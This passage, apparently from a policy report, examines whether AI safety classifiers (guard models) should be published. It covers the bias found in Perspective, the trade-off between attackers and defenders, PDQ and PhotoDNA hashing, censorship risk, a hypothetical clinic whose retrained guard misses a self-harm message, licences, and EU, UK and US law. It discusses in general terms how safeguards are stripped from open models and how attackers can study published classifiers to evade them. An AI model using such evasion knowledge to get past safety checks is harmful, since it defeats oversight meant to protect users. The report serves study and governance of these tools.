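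Tse and colleagues also argue that guards deter unsophisticated actors. This holds for people using someone else's product. It is less convincing for people willing to download a model because, under the same framework, a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and share the result for unskilled users to run. 10a Labs' count suggests that these users have thousands of such versions to choose from.

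A guard doesn't stop someone who runs a model privately and wants harmful output, such as malware, scam messages or help planning an attack. For these harms, the decision to publish the weights has to be based on what the model can do without a guard. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way before release by training private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that they stayed below the level it classes as "High" risk. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching the specially trained version.

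Publishing a guard with the weights would not fix a model that failed such a test, but the developer could delay publishing the weights. Z.AI delayed the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own servers. Z.AI could enforce a guard until it published the weights, which it did only after completing its safety evaluations.

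## Should safety classifiers be published?

Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of what people might do with the model. A guard model carries less of that risk because it is designed to return verdicts, not to write malware. People object to publishing guards for other reasons: attackers may learn how to get past them, some are trained on material that nobody may lawfully share, and governments may use them to silence people. The strength of these objections depends mostly on facts: whether attackers or defenders gain more from studying a published classifier, whether developers can share its training material, and whether censors would manage just as well if nobody published one.

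### The case for release

ROOST, a non-profit, makes the broadest case for publication. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, which introduced gpt-oss-safeguard, ROOST described the model as part of an "online safety commons that can never be withdrawn or rolled back". Anyone with a copy can keep running it even if OpenAI loses interest, whereas Perspective's users will lose their tool at the end of 2026.

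ROOST also argues that many smaller platforms can neither build their own safety systems, as large companies do, nor afford to buy them. At its launch, it called this a "market failure". Its founding partners include charitable funders and technology companies. One of those companies, Discord, released its investigation tool Osprey through ROOST. Discord's director of product policy said that safety tools should be "a shared foundation" rather than a competitive advantage, according to *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey* from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics.

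Coop, which reached version 1.0 in June 2026, is ROOST's free software for human moderators. It sends flagged content to a reviewer, records the decision, and files reports with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* cites one adopter's estimate that it cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95 per cent by running Coop itself. That adopter has tens of millions of users, so a small forum that never paid for such tools would save much less, though it would gain a reporting system.

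A platform that uses Coop still needs a separate classifier to decide what its reviewers look at. Demand for free classifiers is high. Chang, Jernite and Shen report in *Open Collaboration in Action* that an open classifier for sexual images was the second most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025, with 90.5 million downloads a month. Automated systems probably account for many of those downloads, but they still reflect demand because people set the systems up.

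The remaining argument for publishing is that outsiders can inspect a model they can download. At an event that Chang and colleagues describe, one team gave gpt-oss-safeguard controversial statements without a policy to see which ones it would call good. The team wanted to find the model's own leanings, which matter because a guard may rely on them when a policy is vague. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test on omni-moderation, because customers can't remove its built-in categories.

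### A flawed guard stays in circulation

Nobody can withdraw a published guard, even if it is faulty. When OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o in 2025, it restored the previous version for everyone at once. If OpenAI discovered that gpt-oss-safeguard misjudged messages about suicide, it could publish a correction and a warning, but existing copies would keep making the mistake until their operators replaced them. Many operators might never hear of the problem, because a guard gives no sign when it misses a message. Careful deployers pin an exact version, so they would have to switch by hand.

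Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, has a fault of this kind. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", as Hartmann and colleagues point out, and that its errors may fall on minority groups. The warning doesn't change the copies already in use.

A hosted provider can update a classifier for all its users overnight, which lets it correct faults quickly but also change everyone's results without notice, as Jigsaw did when it retrained Perspective.

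Permanent weights also need maintenance. ROOST's tools will outlast any one company's interest in them, but someone still has to fix them. According to its published roadmap, ROOST had not yet hired full-time engineers for its development team as of May 2026, although community members had contributed a great deal.

### Bias that outsiders could measure but not explain

Perspective shows how much outsiders can learn about a classifier by testing it. Researchers could send it any text, and over the years they compiled a detailed record of its biases. Jigsaw's own early tests found that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it names an identity. Hartmann and colleagues review later work, which found that Perspective over-flagged African-American English, LGBTQIA+ posts and reclaimed slurs (insults that a group has adopted for itself), and missed much of the hate aimed at marginalised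 groups.

Scores also varied by language. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97, so any ordinary threshold would have blocked only the English version. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) compared German posts with their English translations and found that moderators relying on Perspective would act on about four times as many tweets in German.

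These errors also affected AI models, because some developers, including Google, used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data. This removed more of the writing by groups that Perspective flagged unfairly, so the resulting models had less chance to learn how those groups write.

Hartmann and colleagues call the disparities "measurable but not explicable". In the case of dialect, the people who labelled the training data may not have known African-American English, their instructions may have told them to mark anything that sounded rude, or the dialect may have appeared mostly in hostile posts. Depending on the cause, the remedy would be to hire other labellers, rewrite the instructions, or collect more text. Jigsaw did not document who the labellers were or how they worked, so outsiders couldn't tell which remedy was right.

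Open weights alone would have let researchers test Perspective without a quota, keep a copy after the shutdown, study which words raised a score, and retrain the model to reduce the bias. To learn why the bias was there, they would also have needed the labels and the instructions behind them. The LoRA-Guard developers could trace their guard's false alarms to overcautious labellers only because BeaverTails, the dataset they trained on, is public.

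Most open guards therefore fall between the two, since outsiders can correct them but often can't explain them. Full publication also creates a privacy problem, because information about labellers' backgrounds and beliefs is personal data. Jigsaw deserves some credit for publishing its finding about "I am a gay man" and running a public competition on the problem. Hartmann and colleagues caution that the amount of criticism Perspective has received doesn't mean it is worse than closed tools that nobody has been able to examine.

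### Do attackers or defenders learn more?

People who want to get content past a classifier can study a published one for as long as they like, with no provider to notice them. How much this should count against publishing depends on what defenders learn from the same weights.

Defenders have learned a fair amount from published classifiers. *TWGuard* trained an adapter for Llama Guard on Taiwanese text, then compared the two guards' verdicts to work out which local expressions the original had misunderstood. But because researchers publish what they find and attackers usually don't, the public record shows that defenders gain something, not whether they gain more than attackers.

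A deployer of a published guard can write its own policy prompt, set its own threshold or add a private adapter, so that someone with the public weights knows only part of the system. A deployer that runs the guard as released lacks this protection. Small platforms are probably the most likely to run it unmodified, so the organisations that gain most from free guards may also be the most exposed.

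Keeping a classifier secret is most useful where a single miss could be very serious, as with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. In these areas, laboratories publish descriptions of their classifiers more readily than the classifiers themselves. OpenAI, for example, has reported that Safety Reasoner outperforms the open version on its hardest test, but it has not released Safety Reasoner or the small classifiers that select conversations about biology for it to review.

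General open guards cover these subjects only broadly. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, puts instructions for making weapons under "Violent" and groups hacking with theft and illegal drug production. A deployer could write a narrower biology policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, but separating routine virology from dangerous work requires specialists. A policy precise enough to make that distinction would also reveal which details matter most, as would the labelled examples used to train a classifier. A laboratory therefore has reason to keep its policies and examples private even if it publishes the weights.

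Withholding the weights also has a downside. Someone who downloads an open-weight chatbot to do harm won't run a safety classifier with it, so keeping a biology classifier secret doesn't stop that person. Secrecy does prevent a company that runs the same chatbot for university researchers from using the classifier to catch the rare dangerous request. Secrecy is most useful for a classifier that protects models on the developer's own servers, where users can't run them without it.

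### Child abuse images as a test case

Companies that look for images of child sexual abuse have answered these questions differently in practice. They use matching tools, which recognise copies of images that investigators have already identified, and classifiers, which estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. Matching tools are not strictly classifiers, but the two best-known ones do nearly the same job, and Meta has published the code for PDQ while Microsoft restricts access to PhotoDNA.

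Both turn an image into a short code called a perceptual hash, which stays similar when the picture changes slightly. PDQ reduces the picture to a 16-by-16 grid of values, then writes 1 for each value above the median and 0 for the rest, which gives a 256-bit code. Its developers recommend treating two images as a match if their codes differ in 30 bits or fewer. Codes for unrelated images should differ in about 128 bits, as two series of 256 coin tosses would. The standard deviation for coin tosses is 8, so 30 is about 12 standard deviations below the average. Real photographs share features, so accidental matches are more likely than this suggests, but they should still be rare.

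Microsoft developed PhotoDNA with Dartmouth College in 2009. The hosted version is free for limited use, but Microsoft's *PhotoDNA Cloud Service Terms of Use* (2018) leave access to the company's "sole discretion" and let it suspend a customer at any time. Customers may use the service only against child sexual abuse material. They must accept audits and let Microsoft tell NCMEC how many matches each customer had. The Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety, licenses the PhotoDNA code free to members and non-members, and usually answers requests within a week.

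Facebook, now Meta, released PDQ as open-source software in August 2019, with a companion tool for video. Users don't have to apply or sign anything. In Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), NCMEC's president, John Clark, said the release would help to identify and rescue more victims.

By the end of that year, researchers from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University had tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from ten investigations. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, found that it still recognised 99.96 per cent of the images after a change of file format, but did worse after heavier editing. They published both results, so police know what to expect, but offenders can read them too. Dalins and colleagues called PhotoDNA "unquestionably effective" in child protection, but complained that its limited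 availability for other work made it less useful to police, who also had to deal with copies of terrorist videos. Microsoft has since accepted part of this argument and extended the licence to terrorist content and intimate images of adults shared without their consent.

Meta's *Building the child protection ecosystem* still lists PDQ among the tools the company uses, so publishing PDQ evidently didn't make it worthless. Offenders may still have learned something from its publication. A full comparison with PhotoDNA would require counting the images that got past each tool, but nobody sees those images.

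PDQ's openness is also limited, because a company that downloads it gets the matching method but no hashes of known abuse images to match against. NCMEC distributes the hashes through separate sharing schemes. Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* reports that a project to convert them into formats that different companies can use had covered more than 784,000 videos by the end of 2025. The table shows what organisations share today. It draws on the terms above, Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* and ROOST's directory *awesome safety tools*.

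| What | Who can get it | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ (matching method) | Anyone | Open source, for any kind of image |
| PhotoDNA (matching method) | Organisations that Microsoft or the Tech Coalition approves | Free under licence, for listed kinds of content |
| Hashes of known abuse images | Hotlines and platforms that take part in sharing schemes | For finding copies of those images |
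| Google's Content Safety API (classifier for new images) | Organisations that register with Google | Free; the classifier stays with Google |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text classifier) | Anyone | Open licence, with the user's own policy |
| The images themselves | Authorised agencies | Illegal for others to possess |

Of the classifiers in the table, the one for text is open and the one for images stays with its provider. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026), an account of a two-day event for 16 member companies, describes both in use. Eleven companies worked with OpenAI's text tools, mostly gpt-oss-safeguard, on problems such as adults grooming children in chat. Six tested Google's image classifier, which now accepts a numerical representation of each picture, so platforms don't have to send Google the picture itself.

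The difference comes mainly from the training material. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024) describes a Polish project that could build a classifier only because specialists at a public agency, who handle illegal material daily, collected and labelled the images. The developers judged that models trained on adult pornography only partly transfer to detecting illegal material. They could print examples of their classifier's false alarms on neutral images and adult pornography, but not of the illegal images it correctly flagged.

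The law gives outsiders little room to check such work. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that England and Wales have created a defence for approved organisations that test whether an AI system can produce abuse images. The defence was not yet in operation in November 2026, and the United States has no equivalent. The defence also concerns image generators, so it doesn't obviously help people who want to train or audit a detector.

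It is also unclear whether publishing an image classifier's weights is legal. Official guidance in both countries treats data that someone can convert into an illegal image as equivalent to the image. Mai and colleagues think this rule fits models poorly, because a model's parameters don't correspond exactly to one picture the way a compressed file does. The rule seems even less suited to a classifier, which outputs a score rather than a picture. Still, a company would want a firm answer before publishing the weights.

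Developers cannot share the training material for this kind of classifier, so outsiders will never be able to trace an error to its labels, as they could with BeaverTails. The Australian test, in which a body that may lawfully hold the images tests the tool and publishes the results, is a workable substitute. An authorised body could test a classifier this way without the developer releasing it publicly.

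### Who defines harm?

Publishing a safety classifier doesn't reveal the rules its developer follows. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) welcomed gpt-oss-safeguard but noted that OpenAI had withheld the policies and examples behind its own safety systems. "Transparency has reached the technical layer, but not yet the normative one," it concluded. Hugging Face wants communities to help write shared definitions of risk, and public registries of the safeguards they develop.

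A deployer that writes its own policy, such as the crime-novel forum with its rule on spoilers, largely doesn't need OpenAI's. A platform that has to decide when a joke about suicide becomes a warning sign has more reason to want it, because OpenAI has already settled thousands of such cases, which a platform new to them can learn from. OpenAI's users also have an interest in seeing the policy, since they are subject to its rules whether or not they ever run a guard.

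Hartmann and colleagues observe that guards such as Llama Guard move the power to choose definitions to whoever writes the policy prompt. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), which presents a model for moderating hate speech, argues that such decisions should stay with the communities concerned. It also lists "aggressive censorship" among the possible misuses of the model. Once the developers have published the weights, they can't enforce that preference.

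A written definition can leave out much of how a classifier behaves. Qwen3Guard's "Politically Sensitive Topics" category is defined to cover only the deliberate spread of demonstrably false information about governments, historical events or public figures. In practice, the guard comes closer to flagging political discussion as such, as the category's name suggests, since most of its false alarms in the Taiwanese tests were harmless prompts about politics.

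Most of those prompts probably carried the "controversial" label, since false alarms fell sharply when the testers counted that label as safe. To produce the label, Alibaba's developers trained some models to lean strict and others to lean lenient, then marked as controversial every example on which the two kinds disagreed. Larger Qwen models had supplied many of the original labels by vote. Perhaps nobody at Alibaba decided that ordinary political discussion was controversial. The tendency to label it that way could have come from those larger models, from the keywords the developers used to generate examples, or from human labellers. The team described its 1.19 million training examples only in outline, so outsiders are in the same position as Perspective's critics, even though they have the weights.

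Chinese regulation may be part of the explanation. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a national standard that requires AI providers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions across 31 categories of risk. Other rules forbid output that "harms the national image".

A newer Chinese guard has a more explicit taxonomy. *SingGuard* (2026) lists a group of political categories, including "subversive political advocacy", which covers propaganda for fundamentally changing an existing political system, and attacks on political figures, which include "malicious caricature". Read literally, the first would cover a republican campaigning in a monarchy, and the second would cover many newspaper cartoons. But the wording is public, so a deployer can read these categories and leave them out. According to the download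 page, inclusionAI's *SingGuard 8b*, the model judges content only against the rules it receives.

Closed services can also produce unexpected political patterns. Dai and colleagues sent OpenAI's moderation endpoint Wikipedia pages on many subjects. It flagged 5.2 per cent of the pages on topics sensitive in China, the highest rate of any group. It probably flagged them for violence rather than politics, since violence accounted for 81.5 per cent of everything the endpoint flagged and the group includes pages on subjects such as the persecution of Uyghurs. DeepSeek's model refused 30.9 per cent of the same group.

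### Would censors manage without open guards?

A safety classifier that applies any policy it is given will also apply a censor's. If the crime-novel forum's policy prompt prohibited criticism of the mayor instead of plot details, the model would still return 1, 0 or R. Nothing in the software distinguishes a moderator removing spoilers from an official removing complaints, and the people whose posts disappear may never see the policy.

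Matching tools work the same way, because they find whatever is on the list. Meta (2022) said that its free matching software, which builds on its earlier open tools, works for "any type of violating content", so it would be as useful against photographs of a protest as against terrorist videos. Microsoft's licence for PhotoDNA addresses this danger by limiting what the tool may be used for and allowing audits. An open-source release gives up both controls. Public opposition can also matter. Apple developed a matching tool called NeuralHash and dropped its plans to use it after critics objected.

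Evidence from China suggests that withholding open guards would do little to hamper censors there. Ryan and colleagues found that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance already sell AI censorship platforms to smaller companies. Chinese law requires those companies to remove banned content, so the large firms compete to make removal cheaper and faster. Further evidence comes from a leaked Chinese dataset of unknown origin, which contains about 133,000 items for training a model to recognise sensitive content in 38 categories, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

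The answer could be different where commercial tools are weak. Ryan and colleagues report that most commercial models, including DeepSeek's, handle languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for monitoring public opinion, and that the Chinese state is paying for special models because companies have little reason to build them. A free safety classifier that handled those languages well would save the state some of that work. A government without large technology companies of its own would gain even more, because it could quickly download the kind of tool that Chinese firms spent years building.

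Such a government would still need human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for content censors in China and concluded that companies still rely on people for the political and cultural judgement that their software lacks.

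## Who is responsible for an open guard model?

When OpenAI's moderation endpoint makes a mistake, its customers know which company ran the model. An open guard can contain the work of four or five organisations, and the earlier ones usually know nothing about those that built on their work.

### A missed message at a clinic

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions and changes their appointments. The chatbot's guard began as Llama 2, a language model that Meta trained and then fine-tuned into Llama Guard. NVIDIA trained its defensive Aegis adapter for Llama Guard. The adapter flagged too many ordinary questions about medicines, so a software contractor retrained it on 10,000 example messages and uploaded the new version to Hugging Face, where the clinic downloaded it. The clinic, the contractor and the failure are invented, but the Meta and NVIDIA models are real.

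A patient writes, "Please cancel Friday. I won't need any more appointments. I don't want to be here any more." The clinic's software alerts a nurse whenever the guard flags self-harm. The retrained guard returns "safe", so the software alerts no one and the chatbot cancels the appointment.

NVIDIA's original adapter had a rule for such messages. Its published category list includes text with "confessions or intent of self harm" under suicide and self-harm. The contractor's examples contained hundreds of harmless questions about tablets and pain but nothing from a patient at risk, and the guard learned to let both kinds through. The contractor measured only false alarms, which fell as intended.

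| Party | What it controls | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (base model and original guard) | The weights, the licence and access to the download | Very little, since it doesn't know that the contractor's version exists |
| NVIDIA (adapter) | The adapter, its category list and its documentation | Explain how to test a retrained version |
| The contractor (retrained adapter) | The training examples, the tests and the description of the changes | Test the new version on self-harm messages |
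| Hugging Face (hosting platform) | Whether the files stay online | Remove the files after a complaint, though not from the clinic's computer |
| The clinic (deployer) | Which guard runs, and what happens when it flags a message or misses one | Run the old and new guards side by side, and give patients another way to reach a nurse |
| The patient (user) | The message | Nothing, because the patient can't tell that there is a guard |

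The contractor made the mistake, and a test with 50 self-harm messages would probably have exposed it. Retraining the adapter was not reckless in itself, since NVIDIA tells users in its documentation that they can fine-tune it further. The clinic trained nothing, but it had the most control. It chose the guard, made a flag the only thing that would alert a nurse, and could have gone back to NVIDIA's version the same day, so it should bear most of the responsibility.

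An unmodified guard could have failed in the same way. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces Meta's documentation for a newer guard, defines the self-harm category as responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm. A message expressing a patient's own despair doesn't fit that definition, so a guard could apply it perfectly and still label the message safe. The only error would then be the clinic's choice of guard.

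### What the licences require

Each organisation in the chain passes its files on under a licence. The simplest licence for a guard is Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software for any purpose. Anyone who passes the software on must include the licence and mark the files they changed. Mistral licenses its guard under Apache 2.0, and the download page, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, adds one line telling users not to infringe other people's rights.

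OpenAI also uses Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss-safeguard, together with a usage policy, according to its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). The *Usage Policy* published with the smaller gpt-oss model only requires users to "comply with all applicable law", which they already had to do.

Meta's terms are stricter and apply to every modified version. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires anyone who distributes a modified model to include the licence, display "Built with Llama" and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. If users break the terms, Meta may end their licence, and they must then delete the model. Users must also cover Meta's costs if someone else makes a claim over their use. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission.

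The Aegis adapter and the contractor's version both come under the older Llama 2 licence. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using the model to promote self-harm. The clinic's guard failed to flag a warning sign but didn't promote self-harm, so the missed message probably breaches none of Meta's terms.

The right to run a guard can also depend on location. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives companies based in the European Union no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, although people there may use products that contain them. Llama Guard 4 reads images as well as text and comes under the Llama 4 licence. Read literally, the policy bars a clinic in Lyon from running the guard itself but lets its patients use someone else's chatbot that includes it.

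Comparison tables can omit such details. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model from the software company ServiceNow, marks Llama Guard as permissive and WildGuard as not permissive. A deployer who relied on the label for Llama Guard would miss Meta's restrictions.

### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

For about a year, NVIDIA's main licence for open models took away the rights of users who disabled a guardrail. The June 2024 version had no such rule (NVIDIA, 2024). The April 2025 version automatically ended the rights of anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model, even if they used another guardrail instead (NVIDIA, 2025).

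In October 2025 NVIDIA (2025) added an exception to the licence, so that users lost their rights only if they removed the guardrail without "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April 2026 to replace that licence, doesn't contain the clause. The new licence is irrevocable unless the user sues someone for patent or copyright infringement over the model.

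NVIDIA has since moved its newest models to OpenMDW-1.1, a licence from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Linux Foundation (2026) announced in May that NVIDIA would use the licence for future Nemotron models. In *For Approval*, a request for the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence, Dolan (2026) counted 19 NVIDIA models under it by August. OpenMDW sets no limits on use, and users lose their rights only if they start a patent or copyright lawsuit over the model.

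NVIDIA published its newest guard, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, under OpenMDW in June 2026. It built the guard on Google's Gemma 3, so Google's terms apply as well. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters", so users still have to follow a clause similar to the one NVIDIA has dropped.

The older guards, including NemoGuard and the four-billion-parameter guard in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, still list the older licence. NemoGuard's downloadable adapter is under the Open Model License, but its hosted trial and ready-to-run package are under a separate Community Model License, under which users may not bypass or disable a safety guardrail. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence applies to all three.

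The October 2025 clause probably doesn't affect someone who runs a chatbot without a guard. It covers guardrails "contained in the Model", and a separate guard isn't inside the chat model it protects. The clause's effect on the guard itself is less clear. If a contractor retrained NemoGuard and the new version missed self-harm messages, a lawyer could argue that the contractor had reduced a guardrail's efficacy. Because the loss of rights is automatic, the contractor could lose its licence by accident and never find out.

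| Guard | Licence | Limits on use | Must the user indemnify the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | Apache 2.0 | Respect other people's rights | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 and OpenAI's usage policy | Obey the law | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 licence | Meta's acceptable use policy, plus limits for very large companies and companies in the EU | Yes |
| NemoGuard adapter | NVIDIA Open Model License and Llama 3.1 licence | NVIDIA's guardrail clause and Meta's acceptable use policy | Yes |
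| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | OpenMDW-1.1 and Google's Gemma terms | Google's prohibited uses | Not under OpenMDW |

### What a licence can and cannot enforce

Licence terms do influence some companies. A hospital group that reviews every licence may avoid a guard it could lose the right to use. A developer who finds a copy that breaks the developer's terms can ask Hugging Face to remove it, or sue.

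But the developer first has to discover the violation, and a guard on the clinic's own computer sends nothing back to Meta or NVIDIA. In the *Gemma Terms of Use*, Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It can do that with a model on its own servers, but it can't reach a file on the clinic's disk. Courts have also not settled whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, a developer may have a claim only against people who accepted its terms.

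Chatbot developers also back up their rules with data filtering and trained-in refusals, as *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes. Filtering doesn't work for a guard, which has to learn from the prohibited material to recognise it.

The terms also give the patient little protection. All of these licences provide the model "as is", without any promise that it works. If the patient's family sued NVIDIA over the clinic's use of NemoGuard, the indemnity would require the clinic to cover NVIDIA's costs. The family never accepted the licence, though, so its disclaimers don't necessarily limit what they can claim.

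### The law in December 2026

None of the four main laws discussed here has rules specifically for guard models. They place duties on whoever offers a model, a product or an online service. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the three European laws all depend on someone being able to measure harmful content, since otherwise neither companies nor regulators could tell whether a service complies.

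Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models have had to document their models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Open-source developers are exempt from most of the technical documentation, unless their model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Commission's guidelines do not count a licence as open source if it restricts companies above a certain number of users, so the Llama 4 licence, with its 700-million-user limit, should not qualify. A guard that only returns verdicts is probably too narrow to count as a general-purpose model itself.

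Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on the developer's duties only after a major change. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, so a contractor would need to process roughly 670 billion to reach it. The clinic's 10,000 examples, at 200 tokens each, total two million tokens, so the contractor would have to train on them more than 300,000 times.

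The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. A chatbot that books appointments isn't one, but it might become one if the clinic used it to sort urgent cases. The company responsible for a high-risk system must manage its risks and test its accuracy, and these duties would cover the guard. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system takes over those duties. Suppliers of parts must normally give that company technical information under a written agreement, but people who publish tools under an open-source licence are exempt, so the clinic could not demand test results from the author of an open-source guard. The EU has agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

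The EU's Digital Services Act covers companies that store or publish other people's content, such as social networks. They must explain in their terms how they use automated moderation, and tell users when it played a part in removing a post. Platforms with at least 50 staff or a turnover above €10 million must also publish a yearly report with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools, and they can't leave appeals entirely to software.

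A larger forum that deletes posts with gpt-oss-safeguard would therefore have to measure the guard's errors on its own posts, because OpenAI's benchmark scores don't measure those errors. Most of these duties don't apply to the clinic's chatbot, because it doesn't publish anything. They do apply to Hugging Face, which has to respond to reports of illegal content, but a guard isn't illegal just because it is inaccurate.

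The UK Online Safety Act mainly covers search services and services on which users can see each other's content. In 2024 Ofcom, the regulator, explained that this includes some chatbots, such as those that let users share the chatbot's replies with other users. A chatbot that talked privately with one patient at a time was not covered. In February 2026 the government announced plans to extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots, so a British clinic should check whether these changes now apply to it.

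Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing, human-like relationships, to maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The procedure must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service. That exemption would probably cover a chatbot that just books appointments, but a clinic that offered patients a daily companion for loneliness would have a much weaker claim to it.

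The effects of using, changing or omitting a guard differ between the four laws:

| Law | Using a guard | Changing it | Leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No new duties, except that a high-risk system's risk management has to include the guard | Light retraining creates no duties as a model developer; a substantial change to a high-risk system does transfer duties | Legal in itself, but a high-risk system needs another way to control the same risks |
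| Digital Services Act | The platform has to disclose the automation and, if large enough, report its accuracy | The platform has to keep its description and accuracy figures up to date | The disclosure duties fall away, but the platform still has to act on reports of illegal content |
| Online Safety Act | The service has to describe the technology in its terms if it relies on it to comply | The service has to assess the risks before any significant change | The service still has to reduce the risks, and must record what it does if it departs from Ofcom's codes |
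| California SB 243 | A guard can be part of the required procedure | The operator has to make sure the procedure still works | The operator needs another working procedure or can't offer the chatbot |

None of these laws requires a guard model. They regulate the service, so a company that removes its guard still has the same duties, with one fewer way to meet them.

The EU's new product liability rules may matter more to an injured patient. They apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and they treat software as a product. They exempt people who develop or supply open-source software outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable if the product is defective. Contract terms can't remove that liability. The contractor would find it hard to claim the exemption because the clinic paid for the work. It is less clear whether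 NVIDIA acts commercially when it gives away an adapter. In most countries the patient could also rely on the clinic's ordinary duty of care.

### Signatures and records of changes

After the failure, the clinic would need to find out which guard it had been running and who had changed it. A checksum can identify the file, but an attacker who replaces a file on a download page can replace the published checksum too. A digital signature is harder to fake because the developer signs the checksum with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the developer signed that exact file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing AI models in 2025.

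A signature doesn't show whether a guard works. If the contractor had signed its adapter, the clinic could have checked the signature and still installed the same faulty file. The clinic also needed a description of what had changed.

Some volunteers already document their copies well. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B MLX 6bit* is the page for a compressed copy of Mistral's guard that runs on Apple computers. It gives the exact revision of the original and the conversion program's version and settings, and notes that the copy has lost the ability to read images. It also warns that compression can change borderline verdicts and advises users to run their own tests.

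Licences don't always require such a record. Apache 2.0 at least makes people mark the files they changed, but OpenMDW drops that rule, as Dolan notes, and asks them only to keep the licence and the existing notices. Even Apache's rule would not have helped the clinic much, because a mark that a file has changed doesn't explain the effect. A useful record for the contractor's adapter would have looked something like this, with invented figures:

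| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting point | NVIDIA's defensive Aegis adapter and Meta's Llama Guard, with the revision of each |
| Reason for the change | Too many false alarms on questions about medicines |
| Training data | 10,000 example messages from patients, none expressing an intention to self-harm |
| False alarms on 1,000 harmless messages | 90 before, 20 after |
| Self-harm messages caught, out of 50 | 45 before, 18 after |
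| Contact for problems | A named person at the contractor |

Anyone who filled in the fifth row would have stopped the release. The record is useful partly because its author has to run the test to complete it.

### Who warns people about a flaw?

Developers ask users to report problems. NVIDIA does so on the pages for its guards, and Meta invites reports about Llama Guard 4 and promises to consider improvements for future versions. OpenAI has committed to using feedback from ROOST's community of safety practitioners in its future releases. These arrangements help the next version, but they don't alert people who already have a copy to problems with it, and none of the licences compared above requires the developer to warn them.

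Developers often couldn't reach those people anyway. Hugging Face's page for Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety showed 7,444 downloads in a month but didn't name the users. Meta may have contact details for Llama Guard users, because they have to request access, but it wouldn't know about a flaw in the contractor's adapter.

Hugging Face could probably do the most. Its page for the NVIDIA guard also lists two compressed copies and 29 applications that use the model. The platform could use these links to warn accounts that published copies of a model about problems with the original, and to warn developers whose applications use a faulty adapter. This would miss copies whose authors didn't name the original, and private installations like the clinic's. Deployers of those have to check for problems themselves, so a clinic that pins its guard to one version should make one person responsible for checking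 the pages of the guard, the adapter and the base model every month.

### Five requirements for shared tools

Hartmann and colleagues derived five governance requirements from the end of Perspective, in addition to their five technical ones. The governance requirements were written for tools that researchers use to measure toxicity, but most of them also suit shared guards. The last column applies the governance requirements to ROOST, the closest thing open guards have to a common institution.

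| Requirement | What Hartmann and colleagues ask for | How far ROOST meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Open-source tools that don't depend on one company and are separate from what they evaluate | Partly. ROOST is a non-profit and its own software is open source, but companies such as OpenAI and Mistral make the guards in its model community |
| Transparency | Weights, training data and labelling rules that outsiders can audit | Mostly not. The guards' weights are public, but their developers often keep the training data and the labelling rules |
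| Legitimacy | Definitions of harm written with the people affected, with disagreements on record | Partly. ROOST shares policies from several organisations, but its model community consists mainly of safety practitioners |
| Accountability | Continuous audits by people independent of the maintainers, with published findings and fixes | Mostly not. User feedback reaches developers, but feedback isn't an independent audit |
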